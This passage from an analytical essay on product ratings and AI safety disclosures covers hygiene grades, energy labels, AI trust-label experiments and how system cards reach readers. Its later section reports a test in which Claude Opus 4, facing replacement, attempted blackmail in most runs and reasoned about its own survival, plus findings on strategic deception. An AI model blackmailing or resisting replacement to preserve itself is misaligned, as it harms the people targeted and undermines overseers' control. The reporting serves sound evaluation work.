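A later project in San Francisco had more encouraging results. *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018) reports that after the review site Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning on the pages of restaurants below the same low-score threshold cut purchase intentions by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, perhaps because they cleaned their kitchens or perhaps because they learned how to pass an inspection.

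### Effort follows what is published

Producers can respond to a grade by improving the measures that count towards it and neglecting the rest, which is a form of attention displacement. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found this in American nursing homes after the government's Nursing Home Quality Initiative began to publish some measures of their quality. Scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand also began to respond to the published measures, which gave the homes a financial reason to concentrate on them.

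Lu found no evidence that the homes devoted fewer resources to quality, so they probably moved effort from one kind of care to another. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that nonprofit homes responded as strongly as commercial ones, so profit was not the only motive.

The mechanism operates whenever effort is limited and only part of the work is rewarded. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI developer has ten people working on two hazards. Each hazard would cause 100 units of expected harm a year if nobody worked on it, and each person assigned to it cuts the remaining harm by a fifth. A rating body then starts publishing results for one of the hazards.

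| Staff on the published and unpublished hazards | Harm from published hazard | Harm from unpublished hazard | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, before publication | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 8 and 2, after moving three people | 17 | 64 | 81 |
| 8 and 5, after hiring three people | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The published result improves by about half whether the developer moves staff or hires more. But total harm rises by almost a quarter if it moves staff and falls by about a quarter if it hires. Outsiders cannot tell from the grade alone which has happened. They would need to know the size of the safety team or the results for the other hazard.

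Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, observed the same trade-off in Chinese factories. When workers received a bonus for each piece, they made more pieces, but of lower quality. The experiment, which covered 126 workers, is useful here because the researchers controlled the reward, whereas other influences also affected the nursing homes.

A producer can also improve its grade without improving its quality. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) warned that medical providers may choose patients who will make their results look better. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of reputation and ratings in the nursing home industry, found no direct evidence of false reporting but considered it a strong possibility. Business schools choose which grades to show. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, examined the websites of 240 MBA programmes and found that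 those with poor U.S. News rankings were more likely to display a certification from another publisher, the Princeton Review. The best schools were the least likely to display their rankings, perhaps because their quality was already well known.

The timing of inspections also affects ratings. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes improve in several important ways for a central inspection, and that nearly all the improvements vanish immediately afterward. The resulting ratings probably don't reflect a home's everyday quality, but they still predict which homes are better. If AI developers prepared for tests in the same way, a grade might help a company choose between two models but mislead a regulator deciding whether either is safe enough.

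Thresholds also affect where producers direct their effort. Funds that rose from four globes to five attracted more money, but those that rose from three to four saw no clear increase. In Los Angeles, the revenue gap between a B and an A was about three times the gap between a C and a B. The strongest incentive is therefore to get just over the most valuable threshold, and producers far below it or already above it have less reason to improve. Funds tried to raise their ratings by buying more "green" stocks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Morningstar Sustainability Ratings Deliver Inferior Performance but Drive Asset Flows* (2021).

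### From A to A+++ and back

Even an accurate grade loses meaning if most products earn the top one. The EU's energy label originally ran from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to get. It also tightened its minimum standards for what manufacturers could sell. By the time of Andor and colleagues' refrigerator experiment, an A+, which sounds excellent, was close to the worst class a shopper would find on an ordinary new refrigerator.

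The extra classes made the label worse at showing how good a product was, because they hid the range of the scale from shoppers who saw only one appliance. Like the people in Yu's study who saw a rating with no scale, these shoppers could easily assume a scale that made the appliance look better than it was. Shoppers who compared two appliances could still see which was better, and most of Andor and colleagues' participants were willing to pay extra for an A++ over an A+.

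In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It left room for improvement by setting the standard for an A so high that hardly any products met it at first. A refrigerator could drop from A+++ to B or C without using any more electricity, so a shopper who remembered the old label could easily mistake it for a worse appliance. The letter still described efficiency, not annual consumption, and rescaling did nothing to stop people from confusing the two.

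The Los Angeles hygiene cards had a similar problem from the start. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, so diners could learn little more from an A than that a restaurant was not among the worst 30%. Morningstar avoided this by always giving five globes to the top 10%. But a grade based on rank cannot show whether the whole field is getting better or worse. If an AI rating body used this method, the safest model would always get the top grade, even if it was dangerous.

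### When a grade helps

A grade is most useful when its weights match the harm each measure represents. If failing one test would cause ten times as much harm as failing another, the first should count for correspondingly more, even if the less serious hazard is easier to measure. Some hazards are too serious to average with others. Los Angeles County closed restaurants with severe problems such as infestations, whatever their other marks. An AI rating body could likewise withhold a good grade from any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons.

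The scale also needs regular revision. Current EU rules call for a new scale when 30% of the units sold in a product group reach class A, or half reach A or B, if the technology is likely to keep improving. AI models change much faster than refrigerators, so a safety scale would need revision more often, and its date would need to appear beside the letter grade. Otherwise readers might think a model is more dangerous because it was graded on a stricter scale, or safer because it was graded with an outdated test.

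Finally, a developer should not be able to raise its grade just by improving what is visible. A rating body could choose its tests at random from a large pool after the developer has finished the model, and could repeat some of them without notice after release. The developer would then have a reason to work on every hazard in the pool. It might still neglect hazards outside the pool, so the rating body would also have to check incident reports for kinds of harm its tests missed.

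## Experiments with labels and quality scores for AI systems

Experiments with labels and quality scores on AI products give direct evidence about AI disclosures. Most of them measured how much people trusted a product, but more trust is an improvement only if the product deserves it. Suppose a seal raises the share of people willing to use an AI system from 50% to 70%, whether the system is good or bad. If half the systems are bad, half of the new users end up with a bad one. A label improves judgement when it moves people towards good systems and away from bad ones, and an experiment can detect this only if the researchers know which systems are good. One study fully met that condition by simulating a market in which some AI systems were deliberately bad. None of these experiments used a label about catastrophic risk or deliberate misuse, so conclusions about such labels are still inferences.

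### A seal from an audit

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, a sample that matched the census. They used an existing seal, the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative foundation created for digital services that pass an audit. The audit has 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment of users. Participants considered three low-stakes uses of AI (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three high-stakes uses (diagnosing an illness, approving a loan and hiring).

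The seal significantly increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The AI systems were hypothetical, so the survey could not show whether the extra trust was justified.

The seal also covered less than a patient might assume. For example, one of its reliability criteria requires a provider to keep the service running, but a diagnostic system could stay running while misreading many scans. Interviewees partly recognised this limit. A seal could ease their worries about privacy and data protection more readily than their worries about the model's performance. The rise in trust for high-stakes uses may therefore include a halo effect. It may also be a sensible inference, since a company that submits to an independent audit is probably more careful than one that doesn't. A question about overall trust can't distinguish between these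 explanations.

A seal on an AI product could also easily outlast the model that the auditors examined. A company that passes the audit keeps the Digital Trust Label for three years, with two further audits in that period, but AI developers often replace their models much sooner.

### Graded labels for privacy and trustworthiness

A product without a seal may have failed the audit or may never have applied. A mandatory label with several levels avoids this ambiguity. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested such a label with 102 people and two imaginary products, a smart fridge and a voice assistant. Participants rated their trust in each product and their anxiety about it, first without a label and then with one that graded data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Some labels showed the level as a traffic light and others described it in words.

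As the level went up, trust rose, anxiety fell, and participants were willing to pay more for the product. These results don't show that a good privacy score raised their opinion of anything else, because the trust questions were about the product as a whole, and privacy is a good reason to trust a device that listens to its owner's conversations. Pfeuffer did not ask about any specific quality that the label left out, such as the accuracy of the voice assistant's answers, so this was not a test of the halo effect.

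The experiment gives clearer evidence about format. Participants trusted products more and felt less anxious about them when the label gave the level in words than when it showed the same level as a traffic light. But they would pay a larger premium for a higher level when it was shown as a traffic light. A company might therefore present the same result in words to reassure customers, or as a traffic light to charge more for a safer product.

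*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports a later experiment with 100 people in Germany and Austria. It used the traffic light in a much broader sense, to show how well a product met seven criteria for trustworthy AI that an expert group had set out for the European Commission. Participants saw pictures of imaginary fridges and voice assistants with made-up brand logos, and half of the products also had an advertising slogan. A better traffic-light rating increased trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product, while the slogans had no effect.

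Pfeuffer described the seven criteria to participants, but not how she combined them or how well a product had to do to get a green light. There was no formula, because she had assigned the lights at random. Participants responded strongly to the lights without this information, which suggests that a rating body could change its weights or thresholds without most buyers noticing. Pfeuffer also tentatively suggests that such labels may work whatever their exact criteria are. If so, a green light for privacy alone might reassure people about as much as one for all seven criteria. Comparing the two experiments can't settle this, because they used different people, pictures and trust questions. A direct test would show everyone the same products and vary only what the light covers.

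Pfeuffer tested whether the light affected opinions of the brand and found good evidence that it did not. The data were about 25 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This is only weak evidence against a halo effect on the whole company, because each participant saw 16 unfamiliar logos once each and then rated them from memory. Customers see a real company's name many times, and Pfeuffer thinks repeated pairings might produce an effect.

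Colour may explain part of the response to the traffic-light labels, since earlier research has found that red makes people see more risk. But it can't explain the whole response, because text labels had the same kind of effect in the 2025 experiment.

In both experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with an intermediate one. In 2025 they might have chosen the middle of the scale because they had nothing to compare the products with, but in 2026 the unlabelled products appeared among labelled ones and the result was the same. According to economic theory, if honest disclosure costs nothing, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose, so buyers should assume the worst about a seller who doesn't. Pfeuffer's participants did not make that assumption. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer expecting a red light would therefore do better to leave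 the label off, and only developers expecting a green one would clearly gain by showing it. This is a good argument for making such labels compulsory, though buyers might become more suspicious of unlabelled products once most products carried a label.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted products with a green light more than other participants did, and products with a red light less. Since the lights were random, this stronger reaction isn't evidence of better judgment. Labels may have less effect on people who rate their knowledge lower, who are also the people who most need a simple label.

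### What patients look for on a label

A label has room for only a few facts, so its designer needs to know which ones affect readers. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 American patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. In one experiment, patients compared 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels differed in eight elements, each with two versions. The table shows how many percentage points the second version of each element added to the chance that patients picked a device.

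| Element | The two versions | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Not mentioned → mentioned | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy | Low → high | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a doctor or other provider | Not mentioned → mentioned | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | Not mentioned → mentioned | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-out → opt-in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | Not mentioned → mentioned | 7.3 | 9.0 |
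| Testing | Internal → external | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety management | Reactive → proactive auditing | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that patients care most about approval, accuracy, oversight and added benefit, and less about privacy, testing and safety management. But the labels did not vary these features in the same way. Approval was either on the label or missing, while safety management was always there, described by one of two auditing arrangements that probably both sounded reassuring. Its low ranking shows only that the choice between these two arrangements made little difference to patients. A label with no safety information, or one reporting that the device had harmed patients, might have changed their choices a great deal.

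The effects in the table fit this explanation. The four elements that were either present or absent raised trust by about 14 points on average, while the four that came in two versions raised it by about 7. Accuracy is the exception, probably because the difference between low and high accuracy is easy to understand and clearly matters to a patient. Approval also partly concerns safety, since the researchers defined it as a regulator's decision on whether a device is safe or effective. Some patients may have relied on the regulator for safety and ignored the auditing arrangements.

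The accuracy result is the closest to a test of correct judgement, because a more accurate device is better if everything else is equal. High accuracy raised the chance of choosing a device by 21 points among patients who were good at reading health information, but by only 8 points among the others. Approval also had less effect on the weaker readers, at 6 points compared with 20, even though a plain statement of approval might seem ideal for people who struggle with numbers.

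In a second experiment, the same patients rated four labels one at a time. A line about regulatory approval roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating for containing all the information they needed. It also cut the odds of a higher rating for wanting a second opinion by 37%, while a line about oversight by a doctor cut the odds of wanting a second opinion more strongly by 25%. Similarly, health claims on food packages in the FDA experiment made shoppers more likely to stop reading at the front of the package. Whether it is wise to skip the second opinion depends on how good the device and the doctor are, and both were hypothetical in this experiment.

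The patients agreed that a label was easy to read 87% of the time and easy to understand 84% of the time. However, Zhu and colleagues did not quiz the patients to check their understanding, and readers can easily think they understand a number they have misread.

### A one-page card against a full report

A label may work differently for readers who have to justify a decision. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page summary of an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy, with the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act in a corner. The researchers compared the card with a longer, more detailed report on the same subjects. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each used the card for one system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket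 checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads licence plates.

Participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the company that used the system. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether its writer had used the card or the report.

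| Report → card | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality, out of 5 | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61 → 3.53 | 2.95 → 3.26 | 1.57 → 2.34 |
| Time taken | 7m 40s → 6m 5s | 9m 55s → 7m 24s | 6m 34s → 5m 26s |
| Usability, out of 100 | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Share preferring the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. It also helped people with expertise, and the developers gained the most in quality. The public liked the card the most but gained the least, and their emails with the card still scored only 2.92.

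"Quality" here means that an email was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and gave a range of reasons, not that the recommendation was right. A well-argued email could score highly even if its writer missed the most serious risk, and emails for and against the systems had almost the same average score. The scoring may also have favoured the card, because the researchers gave credit for mentioning risks and safeguards, and the card set these out side by side in one section. A writer could follow that layout and cover most of what the scorers wanted without thinking any harder about the system.

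Some participants were uneasy about how little the card contained. One developer found it too simple and suspected that something was missing from the big picture. The experiment can't show whether he was right, because the researchers did not put a serious problem in the details and count how many readers found it. That would be a much better test of a safety disclosure, and the long report might do better on it. The checkout's card showed a high risk level and the car park camera's card showed a limited one, but the researchers did not vary the level for either system, so it is unclear how much readers relied on it. Bogucka and colleagues do not see the card as a replacement for the full report.

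In an earlier experiment that Bogucka and colleagues describe, Bracamonte and colleagues showed short and long model cards to people without technical training. Readers found the long cards harder to understand, but the short ones made them see the AI as slightly less trustworthy. Which length looked better therefore depended on whether one measured trust or ease of understanding.

### A market with deliberately bad systems

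In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which they knew how good every AI system was. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. After each decision they learned whether the answer was correct, and earned £0.10 if it was. Ten new systems then appeared, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

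The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Each system had an accuracy score from a test and a rating for the quality of its training data. The data rating represented how well the system would work outside the test. Good systems did well on both measures. Bad systems always had poor data, and two thirds of them also had a low accuracy score of about 65%. The other third scored about 90%, like the good systems, so a participant could choose a system with an accuracy score of 90% and get the right answer only 15% of the time.

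Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, and others also saw their accuracy scores. Another group of 30 people, with nine bad systems, saw both accuracy and data quality. The first four rows of the table follow from the experiment's design, and the last row is the measured benefit of showing accuracy.

| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
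|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems among all ten | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Good systems among those with high accuracy | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| Chance of a right answer, any system | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Chance of a right answer, high-accuracy system | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Extra correct decisions out of ten when accuracy was shown | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems in all three markets, and clearly raised the number of correct decisions in two of them. This is evidence against the simple claim that partial figures mislead. Participants who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who saw only names, and chose better systems when they delegated. If they had taken a score of 90% as the chance of a right answer, they would probably have delegated much more often.

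Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment probably used the accuracy scores nearly as well as the scores allowed. The researchers think people used them less well as bad systems became more common. They report that participants picked bad systems 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were bad and 55 points too often when nine were. But with nine bad systems, a careful person who always picks a high-accuracy system will get a bad one 75% of the time, and a rate 55 points higher would exceed 100%. The researchers seem to have used a lower baseline, perhaps the share of all ten systems that were bad but had high scores. If so, participants chose bad systems about 35% of the time when six were bad and 85% when nine were, compared with 33% and 75% for the careful person.

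Participants were much worse at deciding whether to use AI at all than at choosing between systems. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time without help. With nine bad systems, nobody should have delegated unless they could see data quality, yet people without that information delegated about a third of their decisions. With three bad systems, most people would have done better to delegate every time, but they delegated only about 60% of their decisions. The accuracy score helped them choose between systems but not decide whether the best one available was good enough. Regulators face this second, harder question when they decide whether to allow a model.

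### Why full information did not lead to full use

The 30 people who saw both accuracy and data quality could identify the one good system with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. As a result, they each earned on average 147 coins less than they could have expected from delegating every decision, a loss equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30.

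Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Seeing nine bad systems may also have made people suspicious of the good one. The researchers tested full information only in the market with nine bad systems, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the same reason, the experiment gives little support to the idea that simple disclosure is as good as complete disclosure. Erlei and colleagues point out that people who saw only accuracy in the market with three bad systems did about as well as people who saw everything in the market with nine. But the first group had a much easier task, since they would have picked a good system 70% of the time by choosing at random. In the market with nine bad systems, full information added about 3 correct decisions out of ten, while accuracy alone added 0.3, so the missing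 attribute was very valuable where most systems were bad.

### When an accurate partial score would mislead

The accuracy score was useful because of how the researchers had linked it to overall quality. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives the exact relationship:

odds that a high-scoring system is good = odds before seeing the score × (share of good systems with a high score ÷ share of bad systems with a high score)

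In the experiment, every good system and a third of the bad ones had a high score. The ratio in brackets was therefore 1 ÷ ⅓, or 3, so a high score tripled the odds that a system was good. With four good systems and six bad ones, the odds rose from 4:6 to 12:6, or 2:1. A low score was even more informative, since only bad systems had one.

Developers could change this relationship by training their systems to do well on the test. Suppose, in a hypothetical version of the same market, that five of the six bad systems get a high score this way, but only two of the four good ones do, because their developers worked on problems the test doesn't measure. Then only two of the seven high-scoring systems are good, or 29%, compared with 40% of all ten. A careful user who assumed that good systems score higher and picked the high scorers would be right 36% of the time, while one who ignored the scores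 would be right 45% of the time, even though every score was accurate.

Erlei and colleagues did not test such a market, and real AI test results probably lie between the two. Unlike most readers of AI disclosures, their participants knew how often a bad system would have a high score, and they had to answer every question about the instructions correctly before starting. A reader who sees an attack success rate in a news story rarely knows how closely it follows the model's total risk.

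In the experiment, feedback didn't make up for missing information. People who saw only the systems' names made 30 decisions and could find out each time whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. They guessed too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were. Customers who use AI for routine work may get similar feedback, but rare and severe harms provide almost none until they occur.

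## How system cards are read

Nobody checks whether readers understand a system card, whereas Erlei and colleagues checked that their participants understood the accuracy scores before the experiment began. Many people learn about a card only from a headline. The evidence about these readers comes from interviews, press coverage and court filings. It concerns AI disclosures directly, but it is weaker than experimental evidence, and none of it measures how much a card's format changed anyone's estimate of total risk.

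### What readers wanted from a model card

Even short model cards can be hard to use. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people about them. Ten were specialists in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics, and twenty were analysts who used AI models at work without formal training in them. The specialists' sessions lasted about an hour and used documents about a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Only six of the ten specialists were already familiar with model cards.

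One language-processing researcher compared the standard card to the summary of an academic paper. A policy researcher thought it would be fantastic for an engineer but wasn't sure it would meet a client's needs. An AI ethics lead said even clear definitions would do little good unless someone also explained why the results mattered. A user research director wanted more guidance on what to look at.

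That request is reasonable, but it gives considerable influence to whoever answers it. A developer's guidance, like the messages in Conlon's experiment, may draw attention away from everything it leaves out, and the developer has a commercial interest in where readers look.

Crisan and colleagues also designed an interactive card that let readers type in their own sentences, compare the model's performance on different groups of data and see warnings, for example about the age of the training data. They hoped to encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers probe a model before deciding how far to trust it. Interviews can show which features people find helpful, but not whether those features help them judge the model more accurately. Interactivity also suits some risks better than others, since readers can quickly try out a sentence classifier but can't safely check a result about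 biological weapons.

Readers also can't use information that developers leave out. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An empty limitations section may mean that the developer found no problems or that it didn't look for any. Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as average ones, and readers of model cards may judge a model with an empty section just as leniently.

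### From page 28 to a headline

Large developers' system cards contain far more than most people will read. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is more than 120 pages long. On page 28, Anthropic described a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The test gave it evidence that the company would soon replace it, and access to compromising information about the person responsible. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values.

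Anthropic designed the test so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept its replacement. It also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

What readers learned about the blackmail depended on where they looked:

| Where | What it contained |
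|---|---|
| The card's abstract, page 3 | Nothing about blackmail |
| The card's summary of alignment findings, pages 23–26 | The model "sometimes" takes extremely harmful actions such as blackmail; these are rare and hard to elicit, but more common than in earlier models |
| The card's account of the test, page 28 | The 84%, the two options and a comparison with earlier models |
| PC Gamer's headline | The 84%, with no conditions |
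| PC Gamer's article | The 84%, the scenario and the instruction about goals, but not the lack of other options |

The full headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gives the rate as "84% of rollouts". A rollout is one run of a test, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily take the figure as a rate for ordinary use. The headline also quotes the testing firm Apollo Research, which found that the model deceived strategically more than any other advanced model it had studied. The article explains that Apollo had tested an earlier build, and adds that Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the final model but believed that it behaved much like other models on the market.

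The article is better than its headline because it says that the 84% figure needs context and gives most of that context. Someone who read only the card's summary would have learned that blackmail was rare, but not that the model attempted it in most runs of one test. The summary also mentioned the blackmail within one of ten findings, several of them reassuring, so readers who average what they read may have thought it less serious than if they had read about it alone.

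PC Gamer left out some results that matter more to most customers. Anthropic tested the model on about 600 prompt injection scenarios, and the model with its safeguards prevented 89% of the attacks. A customer whose agent browses the web is much more likely to encounter hidden instructions than anything like the blackmail test. The article also doesn't mention that Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. People who read only this article would not have known about these results, which is ignorance rather than attention displacement. One magazine's choices are also weak evidence about the press as a whole.

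### How a behaviour can be both rare and common

"Rare" and "84%" can both be true because they have different denominators. The 84% is the share of runs in one test that showed the behaviour, while "rare" describes how often the behaviour occurs across many situations. In the formula for expected harm, the 84% is a rate, and the exposure is the number of times the model gets into such a situation.

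As an invented example, suppose an agent carries out 100 million tasks a year and, in situations like the one in the test, attempts blackmail at the same 84% rate as it did there. If one task in 10 million creates such a situation, this will happen ten times a year and lead to about eight blackmail attempts. If one task in 10,000 does, there will be about 8,400 attempts. Anthropic gave no estimate of how often such situations arise, so readers cannot tell from the headline figure or the word "rare" how many attempts to expect.

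thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, blamed people who spread the findings "wildly out of context", as if they described common behaviour that Anthropic endorsed. He thought the blackmail was a warning sign for the future but essentially impossible to trigger without trying.

One outside researcher made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's reassurances understated the behaviour. The researcher rewrote a scenario from a later Anthropic study as a more ordinary business decision to switch to another company's model, then ran three versions ten times each. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of the 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to undermine it in only about half. In many runs it reasoned about its own survival. The researcher had not needed long to find these versions, and found it hard to reconcile the results with the claim that such behaviour occurred only in extreme situations.

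In a further trial, the researcher removed an instruction that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals, and the resistance disappeared in ten runs of one version. This complicates the earlier argument and supports Anthropic's view that the behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. But removing the instruction from the study's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. A customer might also write a similar instruction without knowing its effect. Anthropic warned users in the card to be careful with prompts that encourage the model to take initiative.

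The headline is open to the stronger criticism, since a rate from a test with two options means little unless readers know what the options were. Anthropic's "rare" was probably right for blackmail in ordinary use in 2025, and the single attempt in 30 runs is consistent with that. The claim that extreme behaviour was "difficult to elicit" is harder to defend, because the difficulty depends on who is trying and how. Anthropic mentioned several test designs, dozens of variants and dozens of hours of human review, but not how many of the designs produced the behaviour, which would have been more informative than the word "difficult".

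### From 96% to zero

Anthropic reported a second figure for the same model, 96%, in a later study. That was the study's highest rate for Opus 4, while the 84% came from a milder version of the card's test and was not the highest rate even in the card. Someone who saw 84% and later 96% might think the model had got worse, when only the test had changed.

In 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed this behaviour from newer models. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Claude Haiku 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any scenario of the same evaluation. Anthropic believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Training on examples of good behaviour had helped only a little. Adding explanations of why a response was right helped more, as did training on conversations in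 which the model gave principled advice to people facing ethical dilemmas.

The zero on the blackmail test is better evidence because Anthropic trained the model on a different kind of situation. The training used advice conversations in which a human faced the dilemma, whereas in the test the model faced it. If the model had practised only on close copies of the test, a perfect score might have shown only that it had learned the right answer. Its improvement after this training suggests a broader change.

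Even so, a score of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a model attempts blackmail in none of 100 independent runs (another invented number), the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 similar situations a year would lead to about 300 attempts. The test is also well known, so a newer model may recognise it and behave better than it would elsewhere.

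The zero on the blackmail test is also very weak evidence about other kinds of misalignment. A model that never attempts blackmail could still delete a client's files, hide a mistake or break into another company's computers to finish a task. Anthropic raised its rating of the total risk from misaligned models at least twice during 2026. In April it rated that risk for Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to low with Mythos 5.1, after cybersecurity incidents that no blackmail test would have measured.

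### The cost of publishing a bad result

Readers had an alarming blackmail figure for Opus 4 because Anthropic ran the test and published the result. thezvi claimed that OpenAI's o3 would attempt blackmail with far less provocation, and he praised Anthropic for reporting problems that other developers had not looked for. He quoted David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to the only car company that counts the people its cars kill or injure. Such a company would "look monstrously unsafe", but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

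The comparison fits Yu's bacon study, in which even a low figure for saturated fat put shoppers off. A developer that expects readers to react the same way to its test results has a reason to run fewer tests, publish fewer results or describe them more vaguely.

So far Anthropic hasn't visibly reacted this way. Its card for Mythos Preview, published 11 months after the one for Opus 4, was about twice as long and described problematic actions by early versions of the model. Other companies may respond differently, since Anthropic has built part of its reputation on candour. Outsiders also can't see which tests a developer decided not to run. Publishing several developers' results on the same test would reduce the penalty, and Gray Swan's tracker already does this for some hazards.

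### What "low", "High" and "Critical" refer to

A reader who finds the sub-metrics confusing may turn to the developer's overall verdict. Developers usually give this in a word or two, but they use similar words to rate quite different things:

| Words | Where they appear | What they rate | What a higher level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low, low | Anthropic's verdicts on catastrophic risk | The risk that remains | More risk |
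| AI Safety Level 2 or 3 Standard | Anthropic's release decisions for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | The safeguards that the company applies | More protection |
| High, Critical | OpenAI's framework for severe risks | A model's capability in one area | More capability, so stricter safeguards |

These differences still mattered in late 2026. OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do, while Anthropic's "low" for Mythos 5.2 describes how likely a catastrophe is after accounting for the model's behavior and the safeguards against it. Someone who put that "low" and OpenAI's "Critical" for GPT-6.2 Astra on one scale would conclude that OpenAI's model was far more dangerous, which may be true but doesn't follow from the two ratings.

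A more capable model can pose less risk than a weaker one if its safeguards are better. Suppose model A would cause 1,000 units of expected harm a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 99% of that harm. Model B would cause only 200 units, but its safeguards prevent 90%. The remaining harm is 10 units for A and 20 for B. A would rank higher than B on a scale of capability but lower on a scale of remaining risk.

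Readers can mistakenly assume that a model with a low risk rating can't do much harm. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public mainly for this reason, yet concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks overall "remain low". A headline has room for only one of these points, though Anthropic explained both within a few pages of the card.

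A single overall word can also hide large differences in certainty. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave separate verdicts on four kinds of catastrophic risk. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, but "with substantial uncertainty". It also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. "Low" therefore covers both risks that Anthropic thinks it understands well and risks it is much less sure about. Without numbers, readers also can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

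The vocabulary has also changed over time. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic described risk in words, without a rating such as "low". It wrote that the concerning behaviour was not a major new risk and that the model's tendency to misbehave was comparable to earlier models'. It added that greater capability and more powerful uses implied some potential increase in risk. A reader can't place that description on the later scale, so total risk is difficult to follow from year to year, even within one company.

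These verdicts also leave out most everyday harms. The Mythos Preview card has an appendix on how the model handles topics such as suicide and eating disorders, but the appendix plays no part in the conclusion about catastrophic risk. A parent who wants to know whether a chatbot is suitable for a teenager would learn almost nothing from a rating of "low" or "Critical".

### State lawsuits over safety claims

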